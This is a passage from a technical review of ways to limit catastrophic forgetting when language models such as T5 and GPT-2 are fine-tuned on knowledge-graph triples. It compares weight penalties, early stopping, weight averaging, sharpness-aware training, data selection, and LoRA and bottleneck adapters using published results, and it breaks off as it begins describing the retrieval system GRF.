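Replay needs text similar to the original training data throughout fine-tuning, and extra steps to train on it. A weight penalty mostly avoids both needs. It adds a term to the loss that grows as the weights move away from their original values, which stand in for what the model could do before fine-tuning. Training for fewer steps, or at a lower learning rate, is a cruder way to keep the weights near their starting point.

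### Two penalties

An L2 penalty pulls every weight back equally:

L = L_new + (λ/2) · Σᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

Here θᵢ is the current value of weight i, θᵢ* is its value in the original model, and λ sets the strength. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) adds a factor Fᵢ, an estimate of how much the model's old abilities depend on that weight:

L = L_new + (λ/2) · Σᵢ Fᵢ · (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, compare the penalty to springs that tie the weights to their old values, with stiffer springs for the weights that matter most to the old task. They expect to find weights that suit the new task near the old ones, because a large network has many sets of weights that work equally well.

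In the two-weight example, F is 10 for a and 0.1 for b, the factors in the loss on ordinary text. With a strength of 1, training ends here:

| Method | a | b | Loss on triples | Loss on ordinary text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 5.05 |
| L2 penalty | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 1.26 |
| EWC | 0.09 | 0.91 | 0.42 | 0.08 |

EWC reaches the same solution as replay with λ = 1, because in this example the penalty is identical to the old loss. Strengthening the L2 penalty doesn't make it match EWC. Reducing the loss on ordinary text to 0.08 requires a strength of about 6.8, which leaves the triple loss at 0.76.

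A formula from Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, explains the difference:

forgetting ≈ ½ · (distance moved)² · curvature

An L2 penalty reduces how far the weights move, while EWC changes the direction they move in. Curvature is how sharply the old loss bends upwards in that direction. With the L2 penalty, the squared distance is 0.5 and the curvature is 5.05. With EWC, the squared distance is larger, at 0.83, but the curvature is only 0.20.

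Kirkpatrick and colleagues saw the same contrast when they trained a network to recognise handwritten digits, with the pixels shuffled differently for each task. With an L2 penalty, the network kept much of its ability on the first task but couldn't learn the second properly, while with EWC it learned both. Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025), in a replication also called *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, again found that a network forgot much less with EWC than with plain training, but learned new tasks slightly more slowly.

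### Stopping early and training slowly

Plain training passes through (0.5, 0.5) on its way to (1, 1), and stopping at (0.5, 0.5) gives exactly the L2 result without a penalty. Reaching that point takes between six and seven steps at a learning rate of 0.1 and 69 steps at 0.01. The lower rate follows the same path more slowly, so in this example it protects ordinary text only if the run also ends sooner.

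Marek and colleagues found that real networks gain a little more than that from a low learning rate. But a low rate is weak protection by itself. Cui and Chen used a very low one, and their models still got worse on GLUE.

Early stopping also sacrifices the new triples that fine-tuning is meant to teach. Gekhman and colleagues found that models learn unknown facts most slowly, so a run that ends early will mostly have rehearsed what the model already knew.

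### Estimating which weights matter

The factor Fᵢ comes from the Fisher information, a measure of how strongly a model's predictions respond to each weight:

Fᵢ = average of (∂ log p(y | x) / ∂θᵢ)²

To compute the Fisher information for each weight, a researcher runs the original model on old inputs, takes the slope of an output's log-probability with respect to that weight, squares it, and averages over examples. Near a minimum of the loss, this average equals the second derivative of the loss, which is why the values in the example are 10 and 0.1.

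The definition averages over every output the model could give. For a language model that would mean a separate gradient for each token in the vocabulary, at each position. Most implementations therefore use one output per example. van de Ven (2025), in *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning*, compared the usual shortcuts on image recognition, with five small tasks learned in turn:

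| How the importance was computed | Final accuracy |
|---|---|
| No penalty | 69.5% |
| All outputs, all old examples | 84.9% |
| All outputs, 500 old examples | 84.6% |
| One output, drawn from the model's predictions | 83.8% |
| The correct output only | 83.3% |
| The correct output, slopes summed over a batch before squaring | 83.4% |

All versions of the penalty beat training without one by a wide margin, but standard errors of about 0.7 make the smaller gaps between versions uncertain. The best penalty strength, λ, varied far more than the results did. On a simpler digit task, the batched version needed a λ orders of magnitude larger than the exact version, so a value copied from another paper may be useless. Van de Ven recommends saving computation by using fewer examples rather than a cruder formula.

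EWC needs some old data, or a substitute, but only once, before fine-tuning begins. For T5, masked passages from C4 would work. The choice of data determines which abilities the penalty protects. Measuring importance on single sentences, for example, would give little information about the weights that track characters across a page.

### What penalties did to generated text

RecAdam, from Chen, Hou and colleagues (2020), in *Recall and Learn*, avoids old data altogether. It assumes that every weight is equally important, which turns EWC back into an L2 penalty, and then fades the penalty out:

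L = w(t) · L_new + (1 − w(t)) · (γ/2) · Σᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

The weighting w(t) rises from near 0 to near 1 along an S-shaped curve, so training at first mainly keeps the model's weights near their starting values and ends as ordinary fine-tuning. RecAdam also applies the penalty outside Adam's usual scaling. Adam divides each update by the typical size of that weight's gradient, so a penalty included in the gradient would have the least effect on the weights with the largest gradients.

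With BERT-base, the average score on the four GLUE tasks with fewer than 10,000 training examples rose from 77.0 to 78.7. RTE, the task most harmed by ATOMIC training, rose from 71.1 to 74.4. These figures are medians of five runs, but Chen and colleagues chose the fading schedule's settings by picking the best, which inflates the figures slightly. They also measured forgetting as distance from the original weights, not as loss of any ability.

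RecAdam is designed for the downstream task. Its schedule would be risky for triple training, because the penalty is gone by the late steps, which do most of the damage. In the two-weight example, training with a penalty that fades completely ends at (1, 1), as plain training does.

In *AdaptSum*, Yu, Liu and Fung (2021) used RecAdam in an extra training stage before fine-tuning. They trained BART-base further on one of three kinds of text, then fine-tuned it to write summaries in six domains, with at most 300 examples each. The scores are ROUGE-1, the overlap of single words with a reference summary, averaged over the domains.

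| Extra training | Without penalty | With RecAdam |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.80 | – |
| 204,000 news articles with summaries | 35.76 | 36.55 |
| The input documents of the summary task | 35.20 | 35.54 |
| A large collection of related text | 35.59 | 35.04 |

The penalty helped slightly in two settings and hurt in the one with the most text, but the differences are under one point and Yu and colleagues report no variance. They suspect that long training moves the weights so far that the penalty becomes large and unstable. Several of their large collections held over a million sentences, about as many as the triple sentences Guan and colleagues used to train GPT-2.

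The clearest success for EWC in text generation comes from a task close to writing from triples. Mi, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Continual Learning for Natural Language Generation in Task-oriented Dialog Systems*, trained models to turn structured input, such as (name = La Margherita, food = Italian), into a sentence for a booking assistant. The models learned six domains one after another, including restaurants, hotels and trains, and kept 250 old examples for replay. The slot error rate counts missing and redundant details as a share of the details a sentence should contain. For GPT-2, averaged over the stages of training, it was:

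| Method | All domains so far | First domain |
|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 28.7% | 31.8% |
| Replay | 8.7% | 8.2% |
| Replay and L2 penalty | 10.5% | 9.2% |
| Replay and EWC | 5.3% | 5.1% |
| Retraining on all data | 4.8% | 4.5% |

EWC removed about 40% of the errors that remained with replay, while the L2 penalty added some. An older kind of network, tested with six different orders of the domains, gave the same ranking. But when that network learned new types of request instead of new domains, the L2 penalty cut the error from 8.2% to 6.9%.

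When asked to recommend Downing College and mention its free entry, a model trained with replay and dropout (which randomly switches off units during training) left out the free entry and wrote "located at located at!" The model trained with replay and EWC got every detail right. The error rate measures mistakes like these, but the two methods had nearly the same BLEU scores (0.588 and 0.590), which is one more reason to count facts directly.

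### Tests on larger models

Šliogeris, Daniušis and Nakvosas (2025), in *Full-Parameter Continual Pretraining of Gemma2*, applied EWC to all the weights of a 2-billion-parameter model while training it on Lithuanian web pages. They estimated importance from MMLU questions and tried six penalty strengths from 0 to 10¹². Without a penalty, scores fell sharply. At the top of the range, the model hardly changed. In between, EWC reduced the drop in scores on all seven English benchmarks and improved scores on five of the seven Lithuanian versions.

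The web pages contained little mathematics, and the model kept its arithmetic only at penalty strengths above a million. Its Lithuanian answers became less fluent from about a billion upwards, which still left a wide useful range. MMLU also served as one of the seven tests, so the MMLU result is easier to get than the others.

An October 2026 test looks worse for EWC at first. In *Fisher-Guided Submodular Data Selection for Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, on 4 billion tokens of medical text. The last two columns give the change in average accuracy from the original model, in points.

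| Method | Perplexity on medical text | Medical questions | General tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 9.5 | – | – |
| Random documents | 7.6 | +0.2 | −3.5 |
| Replay | 8.3 | −2.6 | −0.9 |
| EWC | 7.8 | −0.4 | −1.4 |
| Documents chosen by their method | 6.2 | +5.5 | −0.4 |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that EWC reduces forgetting but severely limits learning. Their figures don't show that the limit is severe. Perplexity on medical text improved almost as much with EWC as with random documents, and the 0.6-point gap on the questions is much smaller than the uncertainty of two to four points per test. Plain training hardly improved those answers either.

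Weight averaging has a similar effect without changing the loss. In *Forget About It*, Kleiman, Dziugaite and colleagues (2025) pause training at intervals, average the current weights with a saved copy from before the task, and resume from the average. If β is the share given to the saved copy, each averaging step multiplies the distance from the original weights by 1 − β. They show that the average exactly solves a problem with an L2 penalty of strength β/(1 − β). The method needs memory for one extra copy of the weights and almost no extra computation.

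In one experiment, Qwen3-1.7B was trained on mathematics and then on law. Raising the saved copy's total share in the weight average from 0.25 to 0.75 increased accuracy in mathematics from 69.9% to 73.0% but lowered it in law from 91.2% to 88.1%. Averaging throughout training gave about two points higher accuracy in law than averaging once at the end, with the same mathematics score. Plain training at half the learning rate gave most of the same benefit, and averaging improved on it only slightly.

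Combining replay and averaging can also work better than using either alone. When the same model learned four text-classification tasks in turn, averaging scored 78.4%, replay 78.8% and the two together 79.8%. In a 14-billion-parameter model with a trainable adapter, averaging beat replay by 1.3 points, but in smaller models, methods with replay could do better.

### Starting from a flatter place

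The remaining factor in the forgetting formula is the curvature. If pretraining had left the weight a with a curvature of 5 instead of 10, the same plain triple training would do about half the damage (2.55 instead of 5.05).

Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) looks for such flat places. At each step it first moves the weights a short way in the direction that raises the loss most, computes the gradient there, and applies that gradient to the weights it started from. Each step therefore takes about twice as much computation. Watts and colleagues used SAM during pretraining. In models with 60 million parameters, later training on program code raised the loss on pretraining text by 0.1 after SAM and by 0.5 after standard pretraining, when both kinds of model had learned the code equally well.

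They then trained the finished OLMo-2-1B model on 50 billion more tokens, just over 1% of what it had already seen. The SAM version started slightly weaker, scoring 42.9 on a set of benchmarks against 43.2. After further training, it had forgotten 22% to 35% less on three of four datasets, two of mathematics and one of general instructions, but did no better on the fourth, about music. Smaller models pretrained with SAM also forgot less when EWC protected the later training, so the benefits of the two methods add up. A team using T5 could run extra infilling with SAM before training on the triples, but 50 billion tokens is a lot of extra training for a safeguard.

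Li and colleagues used sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) during fine-tuning. Llama-2-7B averaged 51.9% on general tests before a second round of instruction tuning, 45.2% after standard tuning and 52.2% after tuning with SAM. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the figures were 61.5%, 52.2% and 62.0%. TinyLlama showed no forgetting with either method. These gains cannot be credited only to the flatter minima that SAM seeks, because the main comparison equalised computation by giving SAM one pass over the new data and standard training two, and halving the training would itself reduce forgetting.

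### Choosing which triples to train on

Importance estimates can also help select data. The method of Zhao and colleagues computes the gradient each document would produce and gives that gradient two scores, one that emphasises the weights that matter to the original model and one that emphasises the weights that matter little. It then picks a varied set of documents that score well on both.

Surprisingly, removing the score that rewards large gradients on the important weights raised forgetting from 0.4 to 5.0 points. Perhaps documents that exercise those weights also rehearse the old abilities, so selecting them works partly as replay. With the selected documents, Llama-3.1-8B gained 4.4 points on medical questions and lost 0.1 on general tests. With random documents, it gained 0.5 and lost 2.5.

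*Learn More, Forget Less* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler method. It trains for one pass on all the data, records the size of each example's gradient, and keeps the examples with the most typical sizes. This discards examples that are very easy or very hard for the model. On Chinese medical questions, Qwen1.5-7B scored 15.4 on METEOR after training on the chosen half, 12.3 after training on all the data, and 12.0 after training on a random half. Liu and colleagues also report less forgetting. The preliminary pass takes as much computation as one pass of ordinary training.

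Other selection rules are poorly suited to triples. *Upweighting Easy Samples in Fine-Tuning Mitigates Forgetting* (2025) gives more weight to examples the model already handles well. *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Fine-Tuning via Low-Perplexity Token Learning* (2025) ignores tokens that the model assigns low probability. In a triple such as (Pulp Fiction, award received, Palme d'Or), those are the tokens that state the fact. Both rules would suit the story stage better, where the aim is to learn a form of writing rather than new information.

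### Where penalties fail

EWC measures importance at the original weights and assumes that the curvature of the old loss is the same everywhere. Watts and colleagues found that a similar approximation usually overestimated the actual damage, especially when the fine-tuning learning rate was high. An EWC penalty may therefore restrict weight changes more than necessary.

EWC also scores each weight separately, because a full table of interactions for T5-base would have nearly 5 × 10¹⁶ entries (220 million squared). Suppose the old loss were 5(a − b)², so that only the difference between the weights mattered. Moving both to 1 would fit the triples perfectly without raising the old loss. EWC would assign each weight an importance of 10 and stop both at 0.09, leaving 83% of the triple loss. If the old loss were 5(a + b)² instead, EWC would estimate only half the damage from moving both weights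 together.

EWC's memory use grows with model size because it stores the original value and the importance of every weight. For the largest T5, with 11 billion parameters, this takes 44 gigabytes at two bytes per number. Strong penalties also limit the learning rate. In the two-weight example, training works with a penalty strength of 1 and a learning rate of 0.1, but with a strength of 2 at the same rate, each step overshoots by more than the last and training diverges.

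The main risk of a weight penalty is that it can keep the model from learning the triples, because it restricts weight changes that add facts as strongly as changes that damage existing abilities. Choosing the penalty strength therefore requires a trial on a few thousand triples, testing values a factor of ten apart and measuring both recall of the triples and loss on ordinary text. Both measurements are needed because a penalty that prevents any rise in loss on ordinary text may also have prevented the model from learning the triples.

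For story generation, the penalty in the second stage could also tie the weights to either the original model or the triple-trained one. The first option would remove some of the facts just learned from the triples, while the second would protect those facts but also preserve any damage from triple training.

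## Adapters and low-rank updates

A weight penalty discourages changes to the original weights, whereas an adapter leaves them unchanged and stores everything the model learns from the triples in a small set of new parameters. Removing these parameters restores the original model exactly. But the model can use what it learned from the triples only while the adapter is active, and during that time it can do as badly on its old tasks as if it had forgotten them.

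### Two kinds of adapter

Houlsby, Giurgiu and colleagues (2019), in *Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning for NLP*, put small new modules called bottleneck adapters inside each layer of a transformer. An adapter takes the vector x that represents a token and computes

adapter(x) = x + f(x·W_down + b_down)·W_up + b_up

W_down compresses the vector from d numbers to a smaller number, m, f is a simple nonlinear function, and W_up expands the result back to d numbers. The b terms are learned constants. Each layer gets two adapters, one after attention and one after the feedforward part. Their weights start near zero, so at first an adapter passes its input on almost unchanged.

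LoRA adds no layers. It adds the product of two thin matrices to an existing weight matrix W₀:

W = W₀ + (α/r)·A·B

If W₀ is a d × k matrix, A is d × r and B is r × k. The rank r sets the size of the adapter, and α scales its effect. A starts with random numbers and B with zeros, so the model is identical to the original before training. Training updates only A and B.

For one matrix of 768 by 768, the size found in BERT-base and T5-base, the counts are:

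| Method | Trained parameters |
|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 768 × 768 = 589,824 |
| LoRA at rank 8 | 768 × 8 + 8 × 768 = 12,288 |

LoRA trains about 2% as many parameters. A bottleneck adapter with m = 8 is about the same size, with 13,064 parameters including biases. Adapters nearly matched full fine-tuning on GLUE, where Houlsby and colleagues scored 80.0 by adding 3.6% to BERT-large's parameters for each task, compared with 80.4 for full fine-tuning.

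### What freezing protects

Houlsby and colleagues point out that a frozen model with a separate adapter for each task has "perfect memory" of its earlier tasks, because training on a new task leaves the shared weights and earlier adapters unchanged. This holds if the system loads the right adapter for each input. A story generator can't switch adapters this way, because it needs the knowledge from the triples and its old writing skills in the same sentence.

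While LoRA is active, a layer's output for an input vector x changes by (α/r)·(xA)·B. The change is zero only if xA·B is zero, for example when x has no component along the directions that A responds to. Training adjusts those directions to lower the loss on triples, and that loss does not penalise overlap with the directions that ordinary text uses. Any such overlap is the kind that Palit and colleagues analysed between facts, but in a smaller set of parameters.

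In the two-weight example, two adapters with one parameter each differ about a hundredfold in how much they raise the loss on ordinary text, so parameter count alone doesn't limit forgetting. Both adapters freeze a and b at 0 and train a single new number c. If c is added to both weights, it ends at 1, and the loss on ordinary text rises to 5.05, exactly as in plain training. If c is added only to b, the loss on ordinary text rises to 0.05, but the triple loss can't fall below 0.5.

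In *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting In LoRA via Mean-Field Attention Dynamics*, Koubbi, Hernandez and Boussard (2024) studied a simplified attention model mathematically. Their results suggest that forgetting also depends on the size of the LoRA update and the depth of the network, with a threshold in each that separates forgetting from non-forgetting.

In practice, adapters can do damage even at rank 1, the lowest possible rank. Pletenev and colleagues trained rank-1 adapters on DBpedia facts, applying them only to the feedforward layers of Llama-3.1-8B. Each adapter had about 1.8 million parameters, or 0.02% of the model's size, yet the model's MMLU score fell by almost ten points after training on 3,000 facts.

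### Adapters trained on knowledge graphs

The first adapters for structured knowledge date from 2020 and used encoder-only models. In *K-Adapter*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2020) froze RoBERTa-large, which has 355 million parameters, and attached adapters of about 42 million parameters each. These adapters are much larger than bottleneck adapters and contain small transformer layers. They take RoBERTa's hidden states at three depths as input and feed nothing back into it.

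One adapter learned facts by predicting which of 430 relations held between two marked entities, using 5.5 million Wikipedia sentences matched to Wikidata triples. The other learned grammar by predicting which word in a sentence each word depends on. For a downstream task, the system concatenates the outputs of RoBERTa and the adapters.

They tested the result on classifying entities by type (OpenEntity and FIGER) and on finding answers in retrieved paragraphs (SearchQA and Quasar-T). They scored the first two datasets by F1, which combines precision and recall, and the last two by exact match.

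| Model | OpenEntity | FIGER | SearchQA | Quasar-T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 76.23 | 77.83 | 59.01 | 40.83 |
| RoBERTa, all weights trained on both kinds of knowledge | 76.97 | 78.84 | 59.92 | 44.62 |
| Factual adapter | 77.53 | 80.42 | 61.85 | 46.20 |
| Grammar adapter | 76.89 | 79.18 | 61.15 | 45.66 |
| Both adapters | 77.61 | 80.54 | 61.96 | 46.32 |

The adapters beat ordinary training of all the weights on every test here. But the grammar adapter, which learned no facts, produced most of the gain on the two question-answering tests. An adapter that skipped the knowledge training did no better than RoBERTa at classifying entities, so the extra parameters don't explain the gain there. Wang and colleagues didn't run that control on the question-answering tests.

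Lauscher, Majewska and colleagues (2020), in *Common Sense or World Knowledge?*, worked with ConceptNet, so their experiment is closer to triple training for stories. They followed random paths through the graph and wrote them out as text, such as "alcoholism causes stigma. stigma is used in the context of christianity." This gave 34.6 million sentences. They put bottleneck adapters with m = 64 into BERT-base, about 2.4 million parameters in all, and trained them on the text with BERT's usual masked-word task. A second version used the human-written sentences of Open Mind Common Sense. The GLUE results were:

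| Adapter training | CoLA (grammar) | RTE (inference) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.1 | 66.4 | 75.1 |
| ConceptNet, 50,000 steps | 49.8 | 69.7 | 75.5 |
| ConceptNet, 100,000 steps | 48.8 | 64.1 | 74.6 |
| Open Mind Common Sense, 25,000 steps | 49.5 | 67.5 | 75.0 |
| Open Mind Common Sense, 100,000 steps | 53.5 | 68.2 | 75.3 |

The averages barely move, and no drop here is close to the nine points that Cui and Chen's model lost on RTE after they trained all of BERT's weights on ATOMIC. But the two studies used different graphs, and Lauscher and colleagues didn't train all the weights on their own text for comparison. Doubling the training on ConceptNet paths further lowered the score on CoLA, a test of judging grammar, and turned a gain on RTE into a loss. Training on human-written sentences produced no such decline, but its CoLA scores moved by four points between checkpoints,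 so some of these changes are probably noise.

On a special set of inference questions, the ConceptNet adapter's score on those that need world knowledge, such as that Stockholm is in Sweden, rose from 10.3 to 25.6 after 100,000 steps. On questions labelled as common sense, it fell from 29.0 to 24.4. Lauscher and colleagues found that the common-sense questions mostly need several steps of reasoning or a grasp of idiom, which ConceptNet doesn't record. *The Effectiveness of Masked Language Modeling and Adapters for Factual Knowledge Injection* (2022) later reported that ConceptNet adapters that made up 2.1% of a model's parameters also improved the model's recall on the ConceptNet part of LAMA.

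None of these experiments examined generated text. *ConceptNet infused DialoGPT for Underlying Commonsense Understanding and Reasoning* (2022) trains an adapter on ConceptNet inside DialoGPT, a conversational relative of GPT-2. It then trains the combined model to link triples to sentences, with the aim of generating better replies in everyday dialogue.

Later studies that fine-tune larger models on triples use LoRA and mostly test short answers. Pletenev and colleagues also tested free-form answers, but neither they nor Pulici and colleagues, who trained the film adapters, tested stories or other long text.

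### Does LoRA forget less?

The best-known evidence comes from Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*. They trained Llama-2-7B on code or mathematics, with up to 20 billion tokens of raw text or about 100 million tokens of instructions. They compared full fine-tuning with LoRA at ranks 16, 64 and 256, tuning the learning rate for each method. They measured forgetting by the average score on three multiple-choice tests of common sense and science.

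After training on 20 billion tokens of Python, the fully fine-tuned model scored 54.5% on the old tests and the rank-256 LoRA model scored 61.7%. The LoRA model also learned less, solving 22.4% of a set of programming problems, compared with 26.3% for the fully fine-tuned model. When trained on programming instructions, the rank-256 model matched full fine-tuning on the programming problems and still forgot less. Weight decay and dropout, two standard ways to restrain training, did not reduce forgetting as LoRA did.

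LoRA's advantage in retention nearly disappeared on mathematics. After training on mathematical web pages, models scored 61.6% on the old tests with LoRA and 61.3% with full fine-tuning, but the fully fine-tuned models learned far more. Biderman and colleagues conclude that LoRA offers the better trade-off for code and full fine-tuning for mathematics.

They also measured variety, which matters for stories, by having each model write 50 solutions to every programming problem and counting the distinct ones. Full fine-tuning reduced the number compared with the original model, and LoRA reduced it less. The measure is rough because solutions that differ only in spacing count as distinct.

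LoRA probably learns less than full fine-tuning because its updates are low-rank. Biderman and colleagues found that the weight changes from full fine-tuning had a rank 10 to 100 times higher than typical LoRA adapters allow.

In *MMKU-Bench*, Fu, Du and colleagues (2026) tested the question on facts, using two models that handle both images and text, InternVL2.5-8B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B. They used roughly 13,500 changed facts, which replaced correct answers with invented ones, and 12,300 new facts from recent additions to Wikipedia. They also tried WISE, a knowledge-editing method that aims to change specific facts without affecting the rest of the model. After training, they ran 11 tests of general ability. The table gives the share of facts each model answered correctly and the number of general tests on which LoRA scored higher than full fine-tuning.

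| Model and facts | Full fine-tuning | LoRA | WISE | LoRA ahead on general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL, changed | 35.2% | 29.5% | 6.1% | 9 of 11 |
| InternVL, new | 17.4% | 12.7% | 6.5% | 7 of 11 |
| Qwen, changed | 38.4% | 31.5% | 5.9% | 5 of 11 |
| Qwen, new | 18.2% | 11.2% | 6.1% | 9 of 11 |

LoRA did better than full fine-tuning in 30 of 44 comparisons, but in some of the others it did much worse. Qwen's score on MMBench, a broad test of image understanding, fell from 82.2 to 30.3 after full fine-tuning on changed facts and to 9.1 after LoRA. LoRA also learned fewer facts every time, so part of its advantage may come from having changed the model less.

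WISE kept nearly all the general scores close to those of the original models, which Fu and colleagues present as the strength of targeted updates. But the original models already answered about 5% of the new facts correctly, and WISE taught them almost nothing more. Because it hardly changed the models, it had little chance to damage them.

Marek and colleagues got the opposite result from Biderman and colleagues. In their small model, LoRA learned less mathematics than standard fine-tuning and forgot more of the pretraining text. The main experiments differ in several ways:

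| Experiment | Model | New data | Measure of forgetting | Forgetting with LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biderman and colleagues, code | 7 billion parameters | Up to 20 billion tokens | Three multiple-choice tests | Much less |
| Biderman and colleagues, mathematics | 7 billion | Up to 20 billion tokens | Three multiple-choice tests | About the same |
| Fu and colleagues | 7 to 8 billion | 12,300 to 13,500 facts | 11 tests with images | Usually less |
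| Marek and colleagues | 205 million | 10 million tokens of mathematics | Loss on pretraining text | More |

The subject of the training text explains much of the disagreement. Marek and colleagues trained on mathematical web text, and Biderman and colleagues also found almost no benefit from LoRA on that kind of text.

The learning rate is another likely cause. Marek and colleagues used 0.00001 for every method to keep forgetting low, but Biderman and colleagues found that LoRA works best at about ten times the rate that suits full fine-tuning, often between 0.00005 and 0.0005. At 0.00001, LoRA would learn slowly, and a run that stops only when the loss on the new data stops improving could go on for many more steps. This might explain both halves of the result, but each method was run only once, and nobody has repeated the experiment with a rate tuned for LoRA.

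The choice of measure is a weaker explanation. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) also measured the loss of general language-modelling ability, and found that LoRA forgot less even when both methods had fitted the new task equally well. But at high learning rates, LoRA forgot more than full fine-tuning. The LoRA models trained at those rates had many "intruder dimensions", strong directions in the updated weight matrix that are unlike any in the original.

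LoRA tends to forget less than ordinary fine-tuning, but a poor choice of learning rate can reverse this. It can also be combined with methods that reduce forgetting in ordinary fine-tuning. In *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025), the model lost a good deal of its original ability under plain LoRA, and a penalty on the adapter's weights reduced the loss by about four points. The penalty works like elastic weight consolidation, estimating the importance of weights from data that stand in for the original task. It worked better when those data covered more subjects.

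### Repairing a model that has already forgotten

Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HyperRepair*, start from a model that LoRA training has already damaged. They leave it frozen, adapter included, and attach a small side network that reads hidden states from six of its layers. The side network produces a correction to the final hidden state h, just before the model chooses the next token:

h_repaired = h + λ(x) · correction

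The gate λ(x) is a number between 0 and 1 that the side network computes from the prompt x. Training pushes it towards 1 on general prompts and towards 0 on prompts about the fine-tuning subject. When the gate is 0, the model behaves exactly as it did after fine-tuning. The side network has about 10 million parameters, or 0.13% of the model.

A second network, the hypernetwork, writes the side network's weights, so that a newly damaged model needs no repair training of its own. It takes as input the average change in the model's hidden states, relative to the original model, on 150 general prompts. Tang and colleagues trained it on models from nine fine-tuning tasks and tested it on three others: sorting contract clauses, recognising requests to a voice assistant, and answering questions about a passage. These are the average scores on 15 general tests:

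| Model | Original | After LoRA fine-tuning | After repair | Share of loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 63.3 | 54.0 | 61.2 | 78% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 57.1 | 45.3 | 51.2 | 50% |

The repaired models kept 99.5% of their performance on the fine-tuning tasks. With the gate always fully open, Qwen's general scores rose further but its scores on those tasks fell.

Part of the recovery is new learning, since the side networks were trained on labelled examples for the same 15 tests and some scores ended well above the original. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Qwen scored 51.4 before any fine-tuning and 70.4 after fine-tuning on passages followed by repair. Tests not used in the repair training would give a fairer estimate of the recovery.

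The damage before the repair is the more useful finding for triple training. The voice-assistant data had 4,000 short requests, and the model only had to name one of seven intents. After two passes over them with LoRA at rank 64, Qwen's scores were:

| Test | Original | After fine-tuning | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the likely continuation of an event (HellaSwag) | 78.8 | 70.3 | 80.9 |
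| Solving competition mathematics (MATH) | 39.3 | 0.0 | 35.8 |
| Writing a program from a description (HumanEval) | 56.1 | 1.8 | 36.0 |
| Writing a short program (MBPP) | 63.8 | 0.0 | 23.2 |

The loss was moderate on a multiple-choice test but total on tests in which the model had to write its answer, probably because it had learned to reply to everything with a short label, much as mT5 learned to reply "True". Repair restored most of the mathematics score but only about a third of the score on short programs, so repair may need more than a change of format. Fine-tuning on questions about a passage left Qwen's average almost unchanged, at 63.1.

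The tails of triples are also short phrases, so an adapter trained to predict them could do similar damage to writing. A researcher who tested the adapter only with multiple-choice questions would miss most of this damage.

### Choosing a design

Both learning and forgetting increase with rank. Biderman and colleagues recommend rank 256 for code, while Pletenev and colleagues stored 3,000 facts with rank 1. Marek and colleagues cite estimates that a language model can store 2 to 4 bits per parameter. Rank-8 LoRA on every attention and feedforward matrix of T5-base adds about 3.2 million parameters, which would store 6 to 13 million bits at that rate.

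A low-rank update's estimated capacity comes to 5 to 11 bits for each of the 1.2 million triple sentences that Guan and colleagues used, enough to pick one tail from about 40 to 1,800 equally likely candidates. For Wikidata's 35.7 million triples, it comes to less than half a bit each. These figures are rough because the underlying capacity estimates describe whole models, but they suggest that a low rank suits commonsense regularities and can't hold a large graph of arbitrary facts.

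The scale α should grow with the rank r. Most software multiplies the adapter's update by α/r, so a fixed α weakens a high-rank adapter, and raising the learning rate to compensate makes training unstable. Biderman and colleagues recommend setting α = 2r, then using the highest learning rate at which training remains stable. That advice is meant to improve learning of the new task, so a team worried about forgetting should also measure the loss on ordinary text at each learning rate it tries.

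An adapter that has to store facts needs to act on the feedforward layers. Biderman and colleagues found that LoRA on those layers alone learned programming nearly as well as LoRA on all layers, while LoRA on attention alone did worse. Kaplan and colleagues' results with invented places also suggest this. For bottleneck adapters, the survey *Adapter-based Approaches to Knowledge-enhanced Language Models* (2024) describes a design that places one adapter after the feedforward part of each layer. It performed as well as the two-adapter version with half as many adapters.

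A LoRA adapter can be merged by adding A·B to the original weights once, after which the model runs as fast as before. *LoRA* (2021), the paper that introduced the method, claims this as an advantage over bottleneck adapters, which add computation at every layer. Keeping the adapter separate is better during development because switching it off restores the original model exactly for comparison, and the scale α/r can still be adjusted after training. In the two-weight example, halving the effect of the adapter that moves both weights gives the same result as stopping training halfway.

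**Stacking.** The downstream task can have its own adapter on top of the one for triples:

W = W₀ + Δ_triples + Δ_story

Here each Δ is a scaled product A·B. With W₀ and Δ_triples frozen, story training can't overwrite the stored facts, although the story adapter can learn to cancel their effect. The story adapter should be trained with the triple adapter switched on, so that it can correct any terseness the triples caused. If the two are trained separately and added afterwards, neither is adjusted to the other. *A Survey on LoRA of Large Language Models* (Mao, Ge and colleagues, 2024) treats mixtures of several adapters as a separate line of research.

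Training one adapter on triples and then on stories does not protect the facts, because both stages change the same small matrices. Merging the triple adapter and then fine-tuning all the weights puts both the facts and the model's original abilities at risk. When the story dataset has only a few hundred examples, using a second low-rank adapter also limits overfitting. The direct run, which skips the triples, needs its own story adapter trained on the original model. Switching off the triple adapter after story training is a poor substitute, because the story adapter has learned to work with it.

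## Keeping the triples outside the weights

An adapter trained on triples still affects all the text the model generates while the adapter is active. The alternative is to leave the triples in the graph, retrieve the relevant ones for each input and supply them to the model during generation. This avoids forgetting caused by training on triples, although fine-tuning for the downstream task may still cause some.

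Guan and colleagues rejected this approach, partly because matching stories to the graph is hard and following chains of triples is slow. Several systems have since addressed both problems.

### GRF: scoring paths through ConceptNet

Ji and colleagues built GRF, the graph-based model that served as the yardstick when judges compared their two copies of GPT-2. For each input, GRF does the following:

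1. It finds the nouns and verbs in the input that are also concepts in ConceptNet.
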